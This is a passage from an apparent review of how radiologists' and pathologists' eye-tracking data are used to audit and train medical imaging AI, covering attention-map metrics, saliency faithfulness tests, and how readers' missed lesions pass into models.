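| Lower right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

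Correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)^2\,\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.73.

Normalised scanpath saliency uses the fixations themselves. The auditor rescales the model's map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places the radiologist fixated. The four quarters have rescaled values of −1, 1, −1 and 1 and received one, two, one and six fixations, so the score is (−1 + 2 − 1 + 6)/10 = 0.6. Fixations at random places would score 0 on average.

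To measure overlap, the auditor applies a cut-off to both maps and computes the intersection over union. With a cut-off of 0.3, the gaze region is the lower right quarter and the model's region is the whole right half, so the overlap is 0.5.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence treats the maps as probabilities:

$$D=\sum_i G_i\ln\frac{G_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 for identical maps and 0.10 here. It becomes very large if the model gives almost no attention to a place where the expert looked.

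Auditors also use an AUC, the probability that the model's attention is higher at a place where the radiologist looked than at a random place, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The model's map has the same pattern as the average gaze on all X-rays, so most of these scores could look respectable even if the map reflects nothing about this patient. Shuffled measures correct for this, but they can give conflicting results. The shuffled correlation subtracts the model's correlation with the average map (1 in this example) from its correlation with the radiologist's map (0.73), which gives −0.27. The shuffled AUC draws its comparison locations from the average map instead of choosing them at random, and falls to 0.55. That is still above chance because the radiologist spent 80% of her fixations on the right half, compared with 70% in an average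 reading.

### Audits on chest X-rays

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, used 91 X-rays that all five REFLACX radiologists had read. They trained ordinary networks and networks with attention gates (added parts that learn to suppress irrelevant areas) to recognise 14 labels. They compared the networks' maps with the average gaze of four radiologists. For reference, they also scored the fifth radiologist's gaze and a plain outline covering the lungs and the space between them.

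| Map | Correlation | Shuffled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Plain outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

Without the correction, the lung outline matched the radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist did. A correlation of 0.437 is poor evidence that a network examines an X-ray as an expert would, because the lung outline scores higher and is drawn without regard to disease. With the correction, the ranking of the two networks reversed.

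The shuffled correlation supports the researchers' conclusion that a model's map can be as similar to radiologists' gaze as another radiologist's is, but the model and the radiologists both scored barely above 0 on a scale from −2 to 2. On the shuffled AUC, the radiologists scored clearly higher, at 0.558 to the model's 0.529. The comparison was more informative on the 74 abnormal X-rays, where the shuffled correlations were 0.048 for radiologists and 0.045 for the network with gates, than on the 17 normal ones, where both were slightly negative.

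The correlation depended heavily on how the researchers combined the Grad-CAM maps. For the ordinary network, using only the maps for diseases it predicted gave a correlation of 0.252, while combining the maps for all 14 labels equally gave the 0.437 in the table. They suggest this is because radiologists also have to look for abnormalities that turn out to be absent. An auditor who used only the first method could have mistaken a difference caused by the radiologists' task for a fault in the network.

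Kim and colleagues tested six kinds of attention map on chest X-rays, according to Duan and colleagues. All six matched expert gaze significantly better when the network's prediction was correct. If this held generally, poor agreement with gaze could be a sign that the prediction is wrong. However, the gaze data appears to come from one radiologist, according to the list of studies in Moradizeyveh and colleagues' review.

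### A skin cancer audit

In pathology, *Artificial neural networks and pathologists recognize basal cell carcinomas* (Kimeswenger, Tschandl and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison. The researchers trained a network on 820 slides of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, and compared the weight it gave each region of a slide with the regions that pathologists had examined under eye tracking. The network was very accurate (AUROC 0.993, sensitivity 96.5%, specificity 91.0%), but it relied on significantly different patterns from the pathologists (p < 0.0001).

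The p-value shows that the difference was unlikely to be chance, but not how large it was or what caused it. Kimeswenger and colleagues suggest that networks may uncover patterns that pathologists have not used. That could be right, but some difference would be expected anyway, because pathologists often stop before viewing all the tumour, while a network can give weight to every patch of it. The network could also have learned a shortcut from how the laboratory prepared its slides. High accuracy doesn't rule this out unless the test slides come from another laboratory.

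Duan and colleagues make the same point about radiology. A model may ignore useful context that an expert looks at, or use a real sign that she never fixates. An expert also doesn't have to fixate everything she uses. A radiologist's gaze may cover only part of an enlarged heart, so a network whose map covers the whole heart could differ from her gaze while using the same evidence.

### Audits of large models

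Recent audits of medical vision-language models tend to compare the models' attention with boxes or outlines that experts drew, not with gaze. Lee and colleagues did compare Qwen2-VL with radiologists' gaze, but they tested the gaze positions it predicted rather than its internal attention.

These audits require choices about which attention weights to use and how much of the image to count as attended. MedGemma, Google's medical model, turns an X-ray into 256 pieces in a 16-by-16 grid and has separate attention weights in every layer. *PSF-Med* (2026) averages the weights from layers 10 to 20 and keeps the tenth of the image with the highest averages. It then measures coverage, the share of the expert's box that receives attention, and precision, the share of the attended area that lies in the box. With this cut-off, an expert's box that fills 20% of the image can't have a coverage above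 50%, even if all the attended area lies inside it.

*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) reports that many models' attention covers part of the correct region but also spreads over large irrelevant areas. Some maps highlight the edge of a structure more than its centre. The paper attributes this partly to its own smoothing, which spreads attention into neighbouring patches, especially around small structures. *The Next Layer* (2025) compares attention with pathologists' markings of seven kinds of region, including tumour, immune cells and blood vessels, on 300 lung cancer slides. This comparison shows what kind of tissue a model attends to, which a single box or a gaze heatmap can't.

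### How well the maps locate disease

An attention map may disagree with an expert because the map itself is inaccurate. According to Neves and colleagues, Saporta and colleagues found that attention maps usually located disease on chest X-rays less accurately than human experts did. The gap was largest for small lesions and those with complex shapes.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14 and tested both on 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also located. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Results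 varied widely by disease. For the convolutional network, the peak landed on an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but on thickened lung lining only 5.3% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi.

A high hit rate for the heart is weak evidence of skill, because the heart is always in about the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, separates skill from position by drawing a box from each attention map, then moving the box elsewhere. The map passes for a disease only if the original box does significantly better than the best of three displaced ones. For enlarged hearts, a displaced box met the loosest standard on every X-ray. Of the seven other diseases in ChestX-ray14, Grad-CAM and a closely related map passed on two to four. Of the seven or eight diseases tested in a second collection,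 these maps passed on two or three, and radiologists passed on four to seven. The radiologists had a slight advantage because Qiu included only findings that both groups of readers had marked.

### Whether the map describes the model

An attention map can highlight the disease and still misrepresent the model. The map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that affect the output. A basic test of faithfulness is to replace some of the network's trained weights with random numbers. The map should then change completely, but earlier work that Chapagai and colleagues cite found that some kinds of map barely changed. Their own Grad-CAM maps passed the test. After they randomised the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

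Passing that test shows only that the map depends on what the network learned. Occlusion tests more directly which regions affect the model's output. The auditor covers one square of the image at a time, records how much the disease score changes, and builds a second map from those changes. Qiu did this with a 16-by-16 grid and measured the rank correlation between the resulting map and each attention map. For a common convolutional network, the correlation was 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.22 for the related map. These weak positive correlations suggest that even the standard maps are only a rough guide to which regions matter.

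Qiu's own method, PACE, shows how agreement with experts can come apart from faithfulness. PACE multiplies the network's map by a second map of unusual-looking tissue, which comes from another network that has never seen a disease label. At a loose standard of overlap, PACE located 63.6% of the marked abnormalities, compared with 56.9% for Grad-CAM. But its correlation with the occlusion map was only 0.15. The product was a better guide to the disease because it included information that the classifier didn't use. (The gain in overlap also depended on how Qiu drew the boxes, and two other ways of drawing them reversed it.)

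The problem is worse in vision-language models. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied the occlusion test to three versions of MedGemma and to Qwen3-VL. The correlations between attention and occlusion ranged from −0.05 to −0.17, and all were significantly below 0. The models did use the image, but attention tended to be slightly lower in the squares that affected their answers most. If such a model's attention matched a radiologist's gaze, we would learn little from the match about how the model reached its answer.

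A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation. However, it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text, and covering parts of the X-ray had almost no effect. Checking only its attention map would not reveal that it was barely using the image.

### Sensible maps for wrong answers

Even a faithful map may not reveal mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues measured how far attention was concentrated on the chest:

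$$E=\frac{\text{share of attention inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If 90% of the attention falls on a chest that covers 60% of the image, E is 1.5. The researchers then tested whether E was higher when a disease the network reported was actually present. For the convolutional network, the chance that a correct report had a higher E than a false alarm was 48% at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The chance was higher at all three when they compared the network's own confidence instead of E, at 65%, 61% and 69%.

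Combining the two was no better. At the training hospital, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi, reports with concentrated maps were more often right. Adding E to a warning system tuned at the training hospital therefore made it less accurate in Hanoi.

This is partly because the convolutional network's disease score depends on the average of its map, as in *Follow My Eye*. A confident false alarm must come from strong apparent evidence of disease somewhere in the image, usually in the chest, as in a real case.

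Agreement with gaze is a finer measure than E, so these results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues. But anyone who wants to use gaze agreement as a warning sign should test whether it adds any information beyond the model's confidence at a new hospital.

### Changing the image

Comparing a model's attention with a radiologist's gaze works best for finding gross errors. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*, found that a vision transformer's maps for mammograms often highlighted the background, and sometimes the nipple, although the dataset included no nipple disease. The comparison would also expose attention to a hospital marker or an image border, but so would an automatic outline of the breast or chest, which doesn't require an eye tracker. Gaze is more useful for checking attention inside the body, where an outline can't separate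 relevant from irrelevant tissue.

Even an obvious sign that a model is faulty can be misleading. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, 21 to 51% of the transformer's Grad-CAM maps were less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be. But two other methods of computing attention agreed much better with each other than with Grad-CAM, so the fault may have been in the Grad-CAM maps rather than the model.

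An auditor who suspects that a network relies on the wrong part of an image can test this directly by changing the image. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.80, and that covering the hospital marker lowers it to 0.35, while covering the cloudy area in the lung lowers it only to 0.75. The network then depends mainly on the marker, whatever its attention map shows. The auditor can also paste the marker onto healthy X-rays and see whether their scores rise.

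In these tests, the score may change because a grey square makes the image unlike anything in the training data. Covering a square of the same size elsewhere gives a baseline for this effect. Covering one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a patient has fluid around both lungs, hiding either side may leave the score almost unchanged, so the auditor should hide both together.

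An auditor can use gaze data to choose which parts of an image to hide. If a network is still confident after the auditor hides everything the expert examined, it is using something else. In the skin cancer study, researchers could instead hide the tissue that the network weighted heavily but the pathologists ignored. If accuracy fell, they could test the network on slides from laboratories with different stains and scanners. A real sign of cancer should still be useful on those slides, but a trace of one laboratory's methods probably would not.

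## How much of an expert's unspoken skill gaze captures

Researchers often justify training on gaze by arguing that an expert's eye movements contain knowledge that her labels and reports leave out. This is clearly true of location, because gaze shows roughly where the disease is and a whole-image label doesn't. But anyone who can find the lesion could provide that information by drawing a box. The stronger claim is that gaze also captures tacit expertise. If so, a model should learn something from a specialist's gaze that it would not learn from a box or a less skilled reader's gaze.

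Wu and Wolfe describe an old experiment in which Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists where they had looked for a long time but reported nothing. This helped the radiologists, which suggests that their eyes had lingered on some abnormalities they left out of their first answers. In other settings, telling people where they had looked was less useful.

### Telling experience from gaze

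If gaze reflects skill, software should be able to tell experienced readers from trainees by their eye movements. Martinez, Ramirez-Tamayo and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays in *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*. They split each reading into equal periods, laid a grid over the image and counted the fixations in each square during each period. With three periods and a 3-by-3 grid, a reading becomes a list of 27 numbers. The finest division they used produced 4,500. They then trained simple classifiers to label each list "faculty" or "trainee".

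With one faculty radiologist and one trainee, who each read 55 X-rays, the best classifiers had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. With four faculty radiologists and four trainees, who each read 27 X-rays, the best AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.76 for standard measures such as total time and number of fixations.

The perfect score is almost no evidence that gaze captures skill, because with one person in each group the classifier only had to tell two people apart. The test with eight readers has a milder version of the same problem, because the classifier was trained on other readings by everyone it was tested on. Martinez and colleagues also picked the grid and number of periods that gave each classifier its best result, which probably inflates the scores a little. In the two-person experiment, the faculty member's gaze was spread more evenly over the X-ray than the trainee's. The earlier studies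 that Martinez and colleagues cite are evenly split on whether experts cover more or less of an image, so this difference may have been personal style. Testing the classifier on radiologists who were not in its training data would help to separate style from experience.

In a larger pathology study, *Decoding the Visual Attention of Pathologists to Reveal Their Level of Expertise*, Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2024) logged the viewports of 43 pathologists grading prostate cancer on 123 slides. From these logs, their model identified residents with 75.3% accuracy, general pathologists with 56.1% and prostate specialists with 77.2%. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The specialists also agreed with one another more than the other groups did, both in where they looked and in the grades they gave. This agreement is better evidence of skill than the model's accuracy,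 since personal habits would not make ten specialists more alike.

A classifier that identified experience perfectly from gaze might still not measure diagnostic ability. In the pilot study *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, residents and breast specialists fixated the most diagnostic region equally often, 9.7 times per slide on average. They differed in how much they looked at a conspicuous but irrelevant region, yet their diagnoses were about equally accurate. The number of fixations on the diagnostic region was unrelated to accuracy. With only seven pathologists, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

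### Predicting a pathologist's route

A model that can predict where experts look has learned something about how they search. *Measuring and Predicting Where and When Pathologists Focus their Visual Attention* (Chakraborty, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used 1,016 readings, averaging 95 seconds each, from the same 43 pathologists. The software sampled the viewport 20 times a second. The researchers shortened each log to at most 150 points, keeping every change of zoom, the longer stops and the sharp turns.

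The PAT model first predicts an attention heatmap at each magnification. It then builds a route from the centre of the slide, choosing each next location and zoom level based on the tissue and the previous steps.

To compare two routes, the researchers labelled each view by the tissue at its centre, such as benign tissue or a particular grade of cancer, and scored how well the two sequences of labels could be aligned. They also used normalised scanpath saliency, the measure from the previous section on which random places score about 0. The last column below shows how often each method correctly predicted the new magnification when the pathologist changed it.

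| Route | Tissue sequence | Locations | Zoom changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another pathologist, same slide | 0.420 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random places | 0.427 | 0.05 | 19.4% |
| A pathologist's route on a different slide | 0.364 | 0.42 | 29.9% |
| PAT | 0.467 | 0.83 | 14.9% |

PAT predicts locations clearly better than chance. But a route taken from a different slide scores half as high, so a good part of what is predictable is general habit, such as starting in the middle.

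The tissue sequences are harder to interpret. Sequences from two pathologists reading the same slide matched each other no better than they matched a random route. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the low human score to real variation between pathologists, which may be part of the reason. But a measure that scores a random route as high as an expert's is probably too crude to detect skill. With only a few tissue types, long sequences can align fairly well by chance. The comparison also used only 13 slides.

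PAT did worst on zooming, where it was less accurate than random guessing. The part of PAT that predicts magnification receives only a count of how often the pathologist has used each level so far, with no information about the tissue, so it can't learn what makes an expert zoom in. A simpler model got 71% of all magnifications right by always predicting that the zoom would stay the same, so it missed every change. PAT also doesn't predict how long a pathologist stays in one place, and its routes have a fixed length. It therefore hasn't learned when to look closer or when to stop, which are surely part of a pathologist's skill.

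### Expert gaze against trainee gaze

The most direct test of the strong claim is to train the same network on gaze from experts and from less experienced readers. GazeRIB, the large chest X-ray experiment described earlier, comes closest to this test. Gaze from its three residents raised the F1 score about as much as gaze from its five radiologists. The two gains differed by half a point, far less than the uncertainty on each, which is about three points either way.

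Kittisut and colleagues also replaced one of the five radiologists with a resident, which left the number of masks almost unchanged and changed the gain by 0.06 points. When they trained on one reader at a time, only one reader's gaze, a resident's, significantly improved results on an outside collection, and that result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of readers tested.

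This counts against the strong claim, but less than it might seem. The residents all had at least a year of training left, but the paper doesn't report how much they had completed, and some may already have searched much as radiologists do. The masks also left out much of the information that might separate the groups, because they omitted the order of fixations and capped each fixation's duration at 300 milliseconds. In four of the nine readings of each X-ray, an AI system's opinion was displayed beside the image, which could have made everyone's gaze more alike.

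Two studies from the section on pathology give conflicting evidence about how much expertise matters. A network trained to find important regions of skin biopsies raised fewer false alarms when it learned from an expert panel's viewing logs than when it learned from community pathologists' logs. Yet 14 people with half an hour of training produced gaze labels good enough to train a useful detector of dividing cells. Expertise probably matters more when finding the right place requires medical knowledge. A proper test would have specialists and true beginners read the same images on the same eye tracker, and would train on equal numbers of readings from each group.

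### Seeing without looking directly

A tracker records where the fovea pointed, but readers also use the rest of their visual field. Wu and Wolfe cite work by Kundel and colleagues in which radiologists detected faint lung nodules best within 3.5 degrees of the point of fixation. In another experiment, with X-rays shown for 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from fixation.

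A typical heatmap misses most of this. If the blur has a σ of one degree, as in REFLACX, the value each fixation adds to the map falls to 0.2% of its peak 3.5 degrees from its centre. A radiologist could notice a harmless shadow that far from where she is looking, recognise it and move on, and the map would look as if she had never considered it.

Experts also learn where they don't need to look. Wu and Wolfe compare this to searching a kitchen for a pepper grinder without checking the whole floor. A heatmap doesn't distinguish between a region that an expert knew she could skip and one that she forgot to check.

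#### The first impression

The brief-exposure experiments are the clearest evidence of skill that gaze leaves out. As described earlier, radiologists can sense that a mammogram is abnormal after a glimpse too short for an eye movement. *Finding cancer in mammograms* gives the size of the effect in the study by Evans and colleagues. It uses d′, the distance in standard deviations between a viewer's responses to abnormal and normal images. For a viewer who favours neither answer and sees equal numbers of each, the share of correct answers is

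$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Radiologists had a d′ of about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after two seconds, which correspond to 64% and 69% correct. People without training could not do it.

This sense of abnormality doesn't seem to come from searching. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* compared half-second with unlimited viewing of images that included mammograms taken before any cancer was found. Extra time made little difference to how well radiologists picked out the women at risk, so eye movements after the first half-second appear to add little to this ability. The ability depends on expertise, since untrained viewers stayed at chance however long they looked.

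Researchers disagree about whether a glimpse also reveals where the abnormality is. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists guessed the location no better than chance. But *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that when X-rays appeared for 200 milliseconds, nodules irrelevant to the task still drew radiologists' attention to their location, though they did not do so for people without medical training. The same team had earlier found that radiologists could detect and locate a breast mass after 250 milliseconds.

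Both results can be right if there are two kinds of first impression, as *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests. In one, a lesion stands out and attracts the eyes, so an eye tracker would probably record its effect. The other comes from the texture of the whole breast, so there is no one place to look. That would explain how the 23 radiologists tested in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) could detect the gist of cancer in mammograms that hospitals had reported as normal years before the diagnosis.

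To teach a model this second kind of impression, a researcher would do better to show radiologists the image briefly and ask them to rate it, which takes seconds and needs no eye tracker. These ratings are noisy, however. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms on two occasions after half-second glimpses. On a scale where 1 means a radiologist's two sets of ratings were perfectly consistent, only 13 reached 0.6, the study's minimum standard for reliability. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31.

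### What a long look means

Even where the eye stopped, the recording doesn't show what the reader concluded. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched chest CTs for nodules, and the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last one. Twenty of them didn't notice it, but their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average, so a heatmap would mark it as a place that experts examined.

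A long dwell is hard to interpret because a radiologist may stay on a spot when she suspects disease, when overlapping ribs make it hard to read, or when something bright catches her eye. Chen and colleagues add fatigue and habit as possible causes. Wu and colleagues think the cancer specialists in GazeXPErT spent most of their time away from the tumours because they were looking for corroborating signs elsewhere in the body. Training a model to treat dwell as a sign of disease would teach it the wrong association whenever the dwell had a cause other than suspicion.

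Combining gaze with the report helps when a radiologist mentions the finding. If she looks at a shadow for two seconds and decides it is a blood vessel, she will probably say nothing about it. To avoid a false alarm, a model would need the knowledge she used to dismiss the shadow, but neither her gaze nor her report contains it. The intention labels in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* have the same gap because they come from what radiologists said.

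### The same pathologist a year later

Eight pathologists took part in both PathoGaze1.0 experiments, 12 months apart, and saw some of the same slides each time. Thai and colleagues show several pairs of readings in which the same pathologist's fixations and path over the tissue changed considerably, including cases where the diagnosis changed too. If gaze recorded stable knowledge, an expert should read the same slide in much the same way each time.

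The researchers scored the diagnoses but not the gaze. In 70 repeat readings, the pathologist gave the same diagnosis as before 57 times, or 81%. That is only slightly higher than the 76% agreement between two different pathologists reading the same slide in the first experiment. The two sets of slides were not identical, so the five-point difference is only a rough guide.

Some of the change in gaze may have come from differences in set-up. Participants had to provide outlines and written explanations only in the first experiment, and the tracker was less accurate in the second. But scanpaths also vary between viewings in simpler tasks, so the set-up probably doesn't explain all of the change.

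The recordings are public, so anyone could measure how much of the variation matters. They could compare one pathologist's repeat readings of a slide with two pathologists' readings of that slide, and with one pathologist's readings of different slides. If the repeat readings were barely more alike than the readings by two pathologists, gaze would contain little stable individual skill. If the readings of different slides were nearly as alike as the repeat readings, most of the pattern would be habit.

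### Averaging over readers

The usual reply is that averaging removes the accidents and keeps what experts share. The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes. If two readers' scores correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k readers is

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If the 0.31 agreement on first impressions is treated as a correlation, an average over ten radiologists would have a reliability of 0.82. Radiologists agree more in their gaze to begin with, as Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 between their scanpaths. The greater agreement among prostate specialists also suggests that what experts share includes some of their skill.

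But the formula measures consistency, and readers can be consistent for reasons unrelated to skill. In GazeRIB, two readers' masks had an intersection over union of 0.41, compared with about 0.1 for masks of that size placed at random. Much of the difference could arise because every reader looks at the lungs, and averaging would strengthen the effect of that habit along with that of any expertise.

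Averaging can also remove the fixations that only the best reader makes, which are the ones worth keeping if the aim is to capture rare skill. Suppose eight radiologists read an X-ray and one of them lingers on a faint nodule that the others pass over. On the averaged map, the nodule gets an eighth of the weight she gave it, and a cut-off at half the maximum would probably delete it.

Averaging experts' gaze can produce a search pattern that no expert uses. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists searching chest CTs fell roughly into two groups. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through the slices, while "scanners" looked widely over each slice and scrolled slowly. Nobody yet knows which approach is better, and there's no reason to expect a route halfway between them to find more cancer.

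Researchers can avoid some of this by pooling recordings without averaging them. GazeRIB kept each reading as a separate training image, so one reader's unusual fixation kept its full weight in her own masks. The version of PEAN trained on five pathologists' gaze beat every version trained on one pathologist's, although it also had five times as many recordings. Pooling still gives the best reader no more weight than the others. To give her more, researchers would have to identify her by checking diagnoses against biopsies or follow-up, because gaze alone won't show who she is.

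### Gaze and thinking aloud

Researchers can also record unspoken skill by asking experts to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts as they occur, rather than analyse their own minds. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* cites evidence that people can do this without becoming less accurate.

People often describe their own viewing inaccurately. According to *Systematic viewing in radiology*, most radiologists, residents and medical students say they view images in a fixed order, but recordings of their eye movements don't show one. Experts have often practised a strategy until it is automatic and may no longer be aware of it. A model trained on their descriptions would learn the checklist they believe they follow.

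A radiologist who says "that's just a vessel" as she passes a shadow gives her reason for dismissing it, which gaze can't show. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, a paper on second-language reading, similarly recommends eye tracking for fast visual processes and speech for what people are thinking, and suggests combining them. Speech may work less well for medical images than for text, because radiologists have to put visual features such as breast texture into words.

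Ordinary dictation only partly replaces thinking aloud, since radiologists dictate their conclusions and leave out most of the possibilities they rejected. A dataset that recorded gaze while radiologists thought aloud would include many of those rejected possibilities, but the readings would be slower and less natural. It would still miss the first impression of a mammogram, which radiologists can report as a feeling that something is wrong but can't explain.

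## How a reader's misses pass into a model

Expert readers miss some lesions, and gaze datasets include recordings of those misses. A model trained on these recordings might learn to miss the same lesions. The risk depends on whether the reader looked at the lesion and on how training treats the parts of the image the reader didn't look at.

### Three kinds of miss

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody published a way to sort misses by eye movements, using recordings of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. As Brunyé and colleagues explain in their 2019 review, a miss is a search error if the reader's gaze never comes within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if it stays there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stays longer. In a decision error, the reader presumably examined the nodule and dismissed it. About 30% of the misses were search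 errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

The cut-offs are conventions. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, put the line between recognition and decision errors at one second. The 2.8-degree limit is generous, since it covers about 3 cm of screen in every direction at a viewing distance of 65 cm. A gaze heatmap with a one-degree blur falls to 2% of its peak at that distance from a fixation. A nodule can therefore count as fixated under Kundel's rule but have a value near zero in the heatmap that a model learns from.

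In *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), Manning, Ethell and Donovan got a more extreme result with four experienced radiologists, who fixated every nodule they missed. Their gaze stayed on the missed nodules for an average of 3.1 seconds, half as long as on the nodules they detected, and for more than a second in 65% of the misses. They had been told to look only for nodules, which may explain why they looked everywhere a nodule might be.

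### Tumours that no fixation reached

In *Analyzing the Sources of Error in Visual Search of Whole Slide Images*, Thai, Ling and colleagues (2025) classified the misses that ten pathologists at Ohio State University made on lymph node slides in the first PathoGaze1.0 experiment. The pathologists never reported cancer on the 15 healthy slides, but on average they missed it on 46.1% of the 45 slides that had it. The best pathologist missed cancer on 8 of the 45 slides, and the worst missed it on 33.

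Of the 450 readings of slides with cancer, about 207 were misses. Search errors, in which the pathologist never fixated any tumour, made up 67.5% of the misses, or about 140 readings. About 24 more were recognition errors and 42 were decision errors. The gaze recording therefore contains no examples of cancer in nearly a third of all readings of cancerous slides.

| Study | Images | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
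|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel, Nodine and Carmody | Chest X-rays | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Manning and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Thai and colleagues | Lymph node slides | 67.5% | 11.7% | 20.4% |

The most likely reason for the difference is that most of a slide is off screen at any moment. Lung CT has a similar problem. Diagnostic Imaging describes a study in which radiologists' gaze covered only 26.7% of the lung on average. Depending on the radiologist, between 14 and 71 of the 157 nodules never came near the centre of gaze. The radiologists almost never found a nodule without looking near it: 990 of the 992 correct detections were of nodules within 50 pixels of a recorded gaze point.

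The figure of 140 is approximate. When a pathologist has zoomed out, the tracker's error can place a fixation beside a small deposit that she was looking at. Conversely, a fixation can land on a tumour at a magnification too low to reveal it.

Readers may miss an even larger share of lesions in everyday work, where disease is rarer. Brunyé and colleagues' review cites an experiment in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Evans and colleagues found the same tendency when they slipped test cases into radiologists' regular workload. Gaze data would be cheapest to collect during routine reading, but those recordings would probably contain more misses per lesion than laboratory recordings do.

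The Ohio State pathologists' errors were also all missed cancers, which matters if a developer uses readers' diagnoses as labels. They called a slide healthy in about 357 readings, and about 207 of those (58%) were of slides with cancer. If only a fifth of the slides had contained cancer and the pathologists had missed it at the same rate, about 10% of the "healthy" labels would have been wrong.

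### What training does with a missed lesion

The effect of a miss depends on the method and the kind of miss. The table applies when the training program uses the gaze as recorded.

| Use of gaze | Lesion never fixated | Lesion examined and dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour examples taken from fixation maps | No example of this tumour | A tumour example |
| Whole-image label guessed from gaze | Probably "normal" | Possibly "abnormal" |
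| Gaze matched to dictation | No location | No location |
| Penalty for departing from gaze | Attention discouraged | Attention encouraged |
| Mask made from gaze | Lesion removed | Lesion kept |

DeepPFNet, which Ling and colleagues trained on recordings from the same laboratory, takes its tumour examples from the places that pathologists fixated, so a tumour that nobody fixated supplies no examples. If a slide contains cancer but the pathologist fixated only healthy tissue, this kind of method could also train the network to treat that healthy tissue as tumour. Developers can avoid this by discarding readings with the wrong diagnosis, much as Ghezloo and colleagues did with skin biopsies, but they then lose readings of the slides that pathologists find hardest.

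Labels guessed from gaze statistics can be false negatives. If a radiologist never notices a lesion, her gaze recording will tend to look like one from a normal image, and the program will label the image "normal". Yet the network that Saab and colleagues trained on such labels caught more of the small pneumothoraces than one trained on hand labels, even though readers might be expected to miss the small ones most. Their reader was looking only for pneumothorax, so the recordings may have contained few search errors.

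A penalty on the network's attention does more direct harm. *Follow My Eye* bases its penalty on the sum of squared differences between the network's attention, A, and the expert's gaze, G. If the radiologist never looked at a lesion, G is 0 there, and an attention value of 0.6 adds 0.36 to the sum. Training lowers A in proportion to A − G, so it pushes hardest against the network's strongest responses to the missed lesion. If the image has a correct disease label, the classification penalty pushes the other way, and the outcome depends on the relative weights of the two penalties. If the radiologist looked at the lesion for a long time but dismissed it, G is high, and the attention penalty helps the network find the lesion.

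A gaze mask makes it harder for the network to find a lesion that the expert missed. In EG-ViT, for example, only the last layer receives the patches that the expert hardly viewed. If the lesion is in one of those patches, the earlier layers never process it.

Matching gaze to dictation provides no label for a missed lesion, whatever the kind of miss, because the radiologist doesn't name it. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained a network this way. If a radiologist reports consolidation in the left lung but misses a second patch in the right, their training raises the network's predicted probability of consolidation inside the left-lung gaze region and lowers it everywhere else, including over the second patch. The matching also discards long looks at findings that the radiologist dismissed.

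Models can learn to repeat readers' misses even without gaze data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that large collections such as MIMIC-CXR take their labels from radiologists' reports, so a finding missing from the report is usually missing from the label. It warns that a network can learn to reproduce these errors and still score well, because the test labels contain the same errors. Gaze data can make this worse only if it adds misses to those already in the labels or hides lesions that the labels include.

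#### Random misses and systematic ones

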